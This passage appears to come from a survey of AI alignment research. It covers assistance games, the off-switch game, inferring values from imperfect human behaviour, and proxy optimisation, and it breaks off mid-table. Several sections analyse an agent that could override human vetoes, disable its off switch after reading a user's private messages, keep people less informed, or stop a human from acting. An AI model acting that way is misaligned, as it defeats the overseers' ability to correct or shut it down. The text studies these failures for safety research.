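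Larger games are hard to solve. Once we fix the human's policy, the assistant must plan over its own possible future beliefs, and exact solutions quickly become impractical. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees, for a game that the two players repeat many times. In each round, the human sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. With only ten possible preferences and ten actions per player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies.

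Their algorithms guarantee that average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the shortfall from that level shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), or to T^(−1/2) if the players agree on a code beforehand. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case limit, so particular games may be much easier. A larger practical difficulty is that the human must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm, although the assistant can use any of a broad class. The results also assume that preferences don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so they don't cover an assistant that gradually changes what its user wants.

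### An assistant trained in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees so that they could work on larger problems. Earlier experiments had used about ten possible goals or fewer, while their game, set in a version of the building game Minecraft, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, with ten block types and more than 20,000 possible actions. Only the human sees the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1 point.

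Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it barely helped. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depended partly on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the plan was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

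AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search requires the result and reward of each move, and here both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero's network therefore keeps AlphaZero's two outputs, which suggest actions and estimate how good the current situation is, and adds two more. One predicts which block belongs at each location, and the other predicts what the human will do next. The search uses these two predictions to estimate the results and rewards. In training, the network learns to imitate the search's choices and to predict the actual plans and human actions. An extra penalty stops its predictions from drifting towards the most recent houses in its training.

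The table gives results for houses absent from the training data, with a simulated human that imitates real players.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's building actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the advantage doesn't come from extra computation at the time of use. The best PPO variant earned reward only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant rewarded this way might stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

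How well an assistant works depends on the model of the human it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, using recordings of five people building houses. One was a reinforcement learner that approximated the noisily rational person of the formula above. It predicted real people's actions worst of the eight and built far too fast, completing 79% of a house in three minutes when people completed 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which completed 26% in three minutes. Inverse reinforcement learning in general has the same problem, because a learner that relies on the noisily rational model will misread people wherever they depart from it in this way.

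With that combined model as its partner, the assistant reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on model answers, reduced them only to 241. Real people then built the same house under several conditions, after a practice round. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. The AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections, so when a player removed one block from a wall it had built too high, it removed the other extra blocks.

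Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is hard to apply when a single action can be as small as a step to the left. They suggest training language models in a similar way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging at the end whether the task is done. Deceiving the user would then gain the assistant less, because the judge works from the task description. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy for what people want. The Minecraft score was exact because the plan was a list of blocks, and nobody has such a list for what people want in general.

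### The off-switch game

An agent that learns from people has a reason to defer to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves the result about switching off that Russell reports, using a model with one decision. An agent is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the agent does not. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off.

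A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0), which can't be less than the value of acting or switching off. If the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both. The agent gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. It would gain nothing from exposure to a lightning strike that was as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

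Now let the human make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Then:

- Acting is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.
- Waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e.

Waiting is better than acting only if e is less than 1 − p, and better than switching off only if e is less than p. The table shows how the comparison changes as the agent becomes more confident that the action is good.

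| p | Acting | Waiting, if the human errs 5% of the time | Error rate below which waiting beats acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a noisily rational human and an agent whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

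Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, so its slope π′ measures how closely the human's decision follows the action's real value. C is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains because the human's decision depends on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would lose by being overruled if that decision were unrelated to U.

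Sometimes the agent should ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to include an off switch the child could press. Making every agent extremely uncertain about what people want doesn't solve the problem either. In the researchers' simulations, an agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. More uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

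### Fully updated deference

The last row of the table illustrates an objection that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The agent defers because it expects to learn something from the human's decision. As it learns more by other means, it has less to gain from deferring, and eventually the human's mistakes outweigh whatever the human could add, even if the human is as reliable as before. The agent will defer to a human who is wrong almost 40% of the time when p = 0.6, but will override one who is wrong 2% of the time when p = 0.99.

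In this model, waiting for a perfectly reliable human's decision is always better than acting, by a margin of 10(1 − p). But that margin shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so even a small penalty for asking will eventually exceed it.

The agent could also seek out knowledge rather than wait for it to accumulate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes the human's decision the only source of information about U. With other sources, they write, an agent might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose p is 0.6 and the human errs 10% of the time, so waiting for the human's decision is worth 5. If the agent could judge the action from the human's private messages with a 2% error rate, deciding on that basis would be worth 5.8. After a favourable reading, the agent would be about 98.7% sure that the action is good, and by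 its own calculation, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time would lower the expected value.

If the agent's probabilities are accurate, none of this harms the human on average. The numbers in the table are the human's own utilities, so an agent that overrides the human at p = 0.99 raises the human's expected utility. The danger comes when the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose it believes p is 0.99 but only 60% of such actions are good. It acts, for an expected utility of 2, when waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time would have given 5.5. The agent therefore ignores the off switch in the situation where the switch is most useful.

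Learning can produce this kind of confidence as well as reduce it. Suppose the user who walks to the kettle wants hot water, which isn't among the agent's candidate goals. With β = 3, each trip to the kettle multiplies the odds of tea over coffee by about 20, so after two independent observations the agent is 99.8% sure of tea. If it assumes the user errs 5% of the time, a veto lowers its confidence only to about 95%, so it would still expect to do better by making the tea. More trips to the kettle would make it surer.

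### When the agent knows things the human does not

Even perfectly rational people can't count on deference if they lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows this with the file-deletion example, where the best policy runs legacy code without asking. Its average payoff is 1.75, compared with 1 for always asking. If the owner knows everything relevant that the agent has observed, at least one best policy has the agent always defer. If instead the agent knows everything the owner does, at least one best policy has it never defer.

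Between these extremes, giving people more information can make the agent defer less. In a second version of the example there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B. The agent sees the type. Running the code is worth:

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the owner sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the agent always to ask and for the owner to say yes only on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the owner sees the full version number, the best plan is for the agent to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. The owner can then infer from being asked that the code is type B, and says yes on versions 1.1 and 2.0, which raises the average to 4/3.

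Letting the agent send messages doesn't reliably restore deference. If it can report everything it sees, there is a best policy in which it always defers. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. And if people fail to notice what the agent's question implies, giving them better information can lead to worse results, so the agent might have reason to keep them less informed.

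All these policies maximise the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues, who devised the game, argue that they can still be a concern because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. The examples still count against the assumption that better informing the human always improves safety.

### Uncertainty in a learned model

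The off-switch game gives the agent a belief about U. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon have the agent form that belief from data. They treat the problem as a signalling game, in which one player knows something and sends a message to another, who then acts. Here the message is a list of the human's choices between pairs of options. The agent fits a statistical model to these choices to estimate each option's utility and how uncertain that estimate is. It then recommends a new option over the status quo. In their example, the status quo is that a customer-service worker refunds a customer immediately, and the agent might suggest asking for the product back first. The agent can carry out its recommendation, do nothing or defer to the human.

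They prove four results:

- If the human is rational and the agent is uncertain, deferring is always best.
- If the human is rational and the agent is certain, deferring ties with the best alternative.
- If the human makes mistakes and the agent is certain, deferring is never best.
- If the human makes mistakes and the agent is uncertain, it depends on the size of each.

If asking the human reduces the payoff, that breaks the tie in the second case, so an agent that is certain never defers, even to a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* likewise assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff.

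Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon also simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom supplied 30 noisy comparisons. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the utilities, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three agents that represented their uncertainty deferred in some cases and made broadly similar decisions, although their methods varied in accuracy. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't build agents on models that produce only point predictions. This is sound advice, because an agent must be uncertain to defer to a fallible human, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference. Uncertainty also usually shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the result doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference. An earlier version of the work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), leaves repeated interaction for future study.

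*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. According to Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, this generality has two drawbacks. The agent in the model never learns the human's preferences, and an irrational human is one who tries to minimise utility, which few real people do.

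In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an agent that is uncertain about what people want might not defer to them. One is that the agent might not value learning. The proof that waiting is never worse than acting resembles a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. That theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and expect to update by Bayes' rule. Agents that follow some other decision theories will sometimes refuse free information. The case for deference therefore needs either an argument that capable agents must maximise expected utility or designers who make sure that theirs do.

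Neth's other reason is that even an agent that values learning might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. The table shows that at p = 0.99, a 2% chance that the human's decision doesn't reflect their actual preferences is enough to make acting better than deferring.

### How much deference can uncertainty support?

Defenders of the approach can fairly say that p measures the agent's confidence in one action, not in a whole account of human values. An agent may know exactly how its user likes tea and still know little about whether the user wants a new kitchen. It would then defer less on routine choices, where people may be glad not to be asked, and keep deferring on unfamiliar ones. This is a reasonable hope for ordinary assistants but a weaker one for large, complicated plans, because people are also more likely to misjudge those, and the agent compares its own uncertainty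 with their error rate.

Designers could also try to prevent false confidence by including a very broad range of candidate goals and using better models of how people behave. The Minecraft results suggest that designers can build better models of people for a narrow task. For human values in general, they would need some assurance that the true goal is among the candidates and that the agent's model of human error is correct. The theorems assume both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list the effects of a mistaken model among the questions for future work.

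Uncertainty about goals is still useful, because an agent without it has no reason to ask questions and, in every version of the game, will override a fallible human whenever it disagrees. But an uncertain agent defers to people only as a source of information about what they want, so if it learns something seriously wrong, it can also lose its reason to let them correct it. Some researchers therefore look for designs in which an agent accepts correction no matter how sure it is of its goal.

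## Can values be inferred from the behaviour of people who are not fully rational?

Every method of inferring goals from behaviour relies on a model of how people turn their goals into actions. One such model assumes that people are noisily rational, but real people depart from it in systematic ways. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone, however much of it a learner observes, cannot determine both what people want and how they fall short of getting it.

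One formal model describes a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives the value to that person of each action in each state. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

Consider a chess player who can capture a rook, castle, or move her queen to a square where a distant bishop can take it. She moves the queen and loses the game. At least four pairs explain the move:

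| Reading | Reward for capturing | Reward for castling | Reward for the queen move | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to win, but errs | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the best move she sees, but overlooks distant bishops |
| Rational, with odd goals | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the move with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational, with the opposite goals | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the move with the lowest reward |
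| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | Makes this move whatever the rewards are |

Watching more games doesn't rule out the last three readings, because they extend to every position. As with Shah's twitching robot, a reward for doing whatever she does makes her perfectly rational in every game. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner is given the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, every reward function fits, because there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward.

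Some ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning is harmless, such as the scale of the rewards. Other ambiguities can be resolved if the learner can watch a rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains even then, and it can be harmful. For any policy an agent adopts on the person's behalf, there is a reward function that fits the evidence and under which that policy has at least half the worst possible regret.

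### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended reading

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a pair becomes a program for the policy if we add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Conversely, adding a line or two to a program for the policy, such as "give 1 if this is the move the policy makes", turns it into a program for any of the last three readings, so those readings are always among the simplest.

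Reversing the signs of the intended reading produces another pair, in which the player wants to lose but her planner reverses any goal before pursuing it. She makes the same moves, and the description is only slightly longer. Simplicity is therefore almost no help in determining whether she wants to win or lose.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such small operations have short programs. A contrived language could encode the intended pair as a single symbol.

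Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to contain information about which actions were mistakes and how large they were. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people would pay, but the intended pair must also separate the effect of the digits from the effect of liking chocolate.

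Critics reply that the intended pair, however complicated, might still be the simplest way to produce the policy. They add that a similar argument would cast doubt on physicists' ability to separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. This is a fair objection to the unproved part, but it doesn't affect the reversed pair. Even if the intended pair were the simplest, the reversed pair would be only slightly more complex, and no further observation of behaviour could widen the gap.

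Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that count running time, though for two of the three readings they need an extra assumption about the form in which the planner receives the reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three readings as they stand, but someone could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent reading for half of all positions and the odd-goals reading for the rest.

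### Assumptions about when people err

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation cannot supply. In the chess example, it might be enough to assume that people who play usually want to win, and that they overlook distant threats more often than near ones. People often agree in their judgements of one another's motives and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share such assumptions.

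Given some assumptions, researchers can infer much of the rest from data. Owain Evans and colleagues have inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. But any list of biases may leave out an important one. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend replacing the list with a single principle, resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. On this view, the chess player missed the bishop because checking every line of attack takes too long. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a version of this idea that treats biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it assumes people's goals roughly match evolution's.

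The designer also has to choose the normative assumptions. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Normative assumptions make inference possible, but the values a learner infers will partly reflect the designer's view of what counts as a mistake.

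### Evidence beyond behaviour

The way a person reaches a decision may reveal values that the decision alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds four tens, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. These goals are opposites here, but both lead her to call. If we could see whether she reasoned from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, we could tell which goal she had.

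This works only if we know what the parts of her reasoning represent. That is easy in a program whose variables are clearly and accurately named. In a brain, somebody would first have to work out which states represent cards and which represent Bob. The example shows that evidence about mechanisms can distinguish between goals when a single action cannot, but nobody has used such evidence to infer a person's values.

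Asking people different questions is more practical. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the value of each response to a prompt as normally distributed.

 

Comparisons between responses don't determine the zero point or scale of that model, since adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The ambiguity is mild, because neither change affects which response has the higher mean. Asking people how often each response exceeds two fixed thresholds removes this ambiguity, assuming their answers are accurate. For example, if a response exceeds 0 about 84% of the time and exceeds 1 half of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

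### Attributing goals by what they explain

Kosoy rejects the conclusion that behaviour cannot reveal a goal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes scoring each candidate utility function by how much of an agent's competence it accounts for. In outline, when we already know the agent's beliefs about the world, the score of U is

score(U) = (length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by U) − (length of the shortest description of U).

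A goal scores well if it is easy to state but hard to achieve as fully as the agent does. Suppose it takes 50,000 bits to describe everything our chess player would do, and 10,000 bits to describe the simplest program that wins as often as she does. With these invented numbers, the scores are:

| Candidate goal | Shortest policy that does as well (bits) | Description of the goal (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
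| Win | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Make exactly the moves she makes | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Avoid exactly those moves | 100 | 50,000 | −49,900 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lose | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Losing one game is only weak evidence against the view that a player wants to win, because she still plays better than a very short program could. The explanation that she has odd goals fails because describing those goals takes as much information as describing her behaviour. The explanation that she wants to lose fails because she is bad at losing, and a program that resigned immediately would do better.

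This answers the argument from simplicity, because it no longer favours a pair merely for being short. But it excludes the anti-rational readings by assuming that agents are generally good at getting what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann would count as a normative assumption. The assumption is mild for a chess player but riskier for someone who has tried for years to stop smoking, because a desire to keep smoking may explain that person's behaviour better than a desire to stop.

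The proposal is also unfinished. Kosoy doesn't expect it to give a stable answer for things that are barely agents, since there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock. Kosoy conjectured that the inferred goal would be essentially unique for highly capable agents. The conjecture concerned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. Kosoy has since marked the original conjecture as false, though other versions may be true.

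### When the model of human error is wrong

Any assumption about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if the person departs from it at all. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about β, the degree of rationality, and still rank all policies correctly, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred rewards. If it only needs to find the best policies, it is enough that the person has some chance of taking every action and is always most likely to take the best one.

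Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world. Later work by Skalse and Abate showed that even a small error of this kind can produce a dissimilar reward function, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two functions rank all policies identically. They call a distance of 0.5 very large.

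Their theorem about discounting uses a change to the reward function called potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and Φ assigns any number we like to each state. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back on leaving, and with discount factor γ the two cancel. The theorem has three conditions:

- The learner's model of people makes the same predictions after potential shaping, as the standard models do.
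- The discount factor it assumes differs from the person's real one, by any amount.
- In at least one state, the person's action affects what happens next.

The learner then has no guarantee of coming within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true reward function.

To see why, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the real one is 0.91. It can add 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to its inferred reward without changing any of its predictions, so the data cannot rule this out. But at the real discount factor, the added terms no longer cancel across successive steps, and a penalty of 0.01Φ(s′) remains at each step. If Φ is 1,000 for some state, the learner's reward function subtracts 10 each time the person enters it, even if the person doesn't mind being there. A similar theorem covers errors about how actions change the world.

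Small errors in the observed behaviour can also mislead a learner. With β = 1, someone who values one option 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. A learner with limited data could easily confuse them. The person has little at stake here, but the distance measure ignores the size of the rewards and counts the two preferences as opposites. Skalse and Abate prove that, for models that vary smoothly with the reward, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical behaviour.

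These are all worst-case results, so a single extreme pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. A learner that considered only modest or simple reward functions might avoid most of these problems, provided the true one was among them. The theorems show that making a model of human choice more accurate will not automatically make the inferred values more accurate, but they don't show how often a practical learner goes badly wrong. Skalse and Abate recommend checking learned rewards carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

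### What recent identifiability results add

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that observed choices cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor all at once, because they reveal only differences between the long-run values of actions. If we already know one of the three, we can learn more about the others. For example, if we know that a player who is serving gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise, the choice of serve can reveal what the player believes about the chance of winning. Economists often start from beliefs instead and assume that they are accurate, which is a strong assumption.

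Attention creates a similar problem when people compare two answers from a chatbot. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of choosing answer i over answer j as

log-odds = βᵢⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ) + ηᵢⱼ,

where v is the value of an answer on careful reflection, β is how much attention the person pays, and η is a default tendency, such as picking the longer answer. If people choose i 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1. With β = 1, i might be better by 1 with no default at work. But j might equally be better by 1, with a default of 2 in favour of i. For any set of values there are defaults that fit the data perfectly, so a larger model or more comparisons of the same kind cannot help.

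People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose average regret shrinks towards zero with experience. In general, an observer can infer only that person's favourite action in each state. A commuter who tries every route and settles on the train shows that they like the train best, but not whether they prefer the bus to cycling. Under stronger assumptions, close to noisy rationality, the observer can also bound the error in the inferred rewards, depending on how often the person visits each state.

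*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that training on human feedback can produce useful policies even though the data only partly determine the reward. The difficulty comes when someone treats that reward as a measure of what is good for people.

### Choices between incomparable options

A person can look irrational to a learner without making any mistake. Someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album, but has to choose between them repeatedly, may take the egg one day and the album the next. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that a learner assuming complete preferences will see such a person as only boundedly rational.

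The forced choices break two rules that complete, rational preferences obey. Asymmetry means that someone who prefers the egg to the album doesn't also prefer the album to the egg. Negative transitivity means that if X is not preferred to Y, and Y is not preferred to Z, then X is not preferred to Z. Here the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but doesn't prefer the egg with a dollar to the album, or the album to the egg alone. No single set of utilities fits this pattern, so the learner has to treat some of the choices as errors.

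This also affects deference, because an agent that considers people error-prone might override someone who only seemed to make an error because they had to answer a question that had no answer. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon conclude that the learner should allow for incomplete preferences. Developers commonly ask people which of two chatbot answers is better without letting them say that they can't compare the two, so the data don't show which choices were arbitrary.

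### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a learner that recovered someone's preferences perfectly would still have the wrong target. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness and fairness, and a ranking of options leaves those reasons out. If Maria skips a concert to visit a sick friend, her choice shows that she ranked the visit higher, but not that she went out of kindness and so would have stayed away if the friend had wanted to rest. Preferences also change over time and between situations, and expected utility theory has no test for whether a preference is acceptable.

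Researchers often overlook this distinction. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most used preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values. They drew their sample from papers that cite four influential works, three of them about learning from human preferences or feedback, so their finding probably overstates how common the practice is across the field.

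Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. This accounts for cases in which giving people what they want is plainly not the job, as when a good tutor doesn't simply hand over the answers, even if the student would prefer it. But people would still have to agree on the standards. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that a related proposal, to align AI with principles produced by a fair process, moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. Großmann also warns that AI systems may themselves change the values that people later use to judge them. This is as much a difficulty for standards as for preferences.

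Representing people's values as preferences has a good practical defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that preference-based theories have been extremely successful in economics and other fields, and they accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Kosoy goes further and argues that people who learn they have behaved irrationally tend to change what they do. On this view, irrational behaviour mostly reflects noise or limited information and computing power, and a utility function can still describe what the person was trying to achieve. This is plausible when someone misreads a chess position, but weaker for the Allais paradox, where people disagree about which choice is the mistake.

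A system built to follow role-based standards would still need to estimate preferences, since most of an assistant's work is helping people get what they want. It would also face some of the same inference problems. For instance, if its developers taught it the standards through people's ratings, it would have to distinguish a rater who found an answer unacceptable from one who had only skimmed it.

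## How exact must a specification of values be?

A goal that an agent infers from people's behaviour will be nearly right at best, since both the evidence and the model of human error are imperfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in a 2009 essay that this may not be enough, because value is fragile. If we change one part of an accurate description of human values and optimise the world for the result, the outcome may be worthless by the original description. In his example, an agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

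Economists know a milder version as Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) hypothesise an extreme version, that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. These claims all concern strong optimisation. A school that raises its test scores slightly has probably taught slightly better, but the scores become a poor measure of its teaching once it will do anything to raise them further.

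### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. People want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

In their example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being. It might then pass through these states:

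| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could lower one and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Their main theorem gives conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the designers include. One condition is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under some technical assumptions, this holds if, for example, each further increase in an attribute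 adds less utility relative to the resources it requires. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor of 0 stops the loss at 14.1.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that the first condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floors might be high enough to prevent any loss. It is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, but a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

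Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Suppose we value happiness x plus beauty y, where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Neth's condition holds in the first case and fails in the second. The condition is plausible for a world already fairly good in ways nobody can measure, but it applies only in the long run and doesn't show when the decline will begin.

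Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer remedies. The agent could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, or people could keep replacing the proxy as the world changes. By combining the two and choosing the right attributes at each step, people could reach the best possible state. Neth objects that people would then have to measure every attribute and how much it currently matters, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. A more modest plan is to stop the agent whenever things get worse, but people would have to notice the decline in time, and the agent would have to let them switch it off.

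A proxy can also be wrong in ways other than omitting attributes. Neth points out that it might include every attribute but weight them wrongly, or might track something that merely correlates with what people care about.

### Goals that are wrong about a few outcomes

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how much agreement with human values would rule out disaster. In their model, researchers check that an agent's value function g is close to the human value function f, then let the agent optimise the world for g.

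They define an optimiser by what it does to probabilities. It takes a target g, a starting distribution p that gives every state some chance, and a level of power k, and it returns a new distribution. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, the expected value of the target never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states that are as good as possible according to the target. One example has the same form as the model of a noisily rational person:

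P(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(k × g(x)).

A proxy is catastrophic if, for every such optimiser and every starting distribution, expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as power grows. It is η-catastrophic if expected human value ends up no higher than η, a level below the best people could have had.

In a railway example, two trains approach a junction and an agent controls two switches. People most want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

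| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Agent's value |
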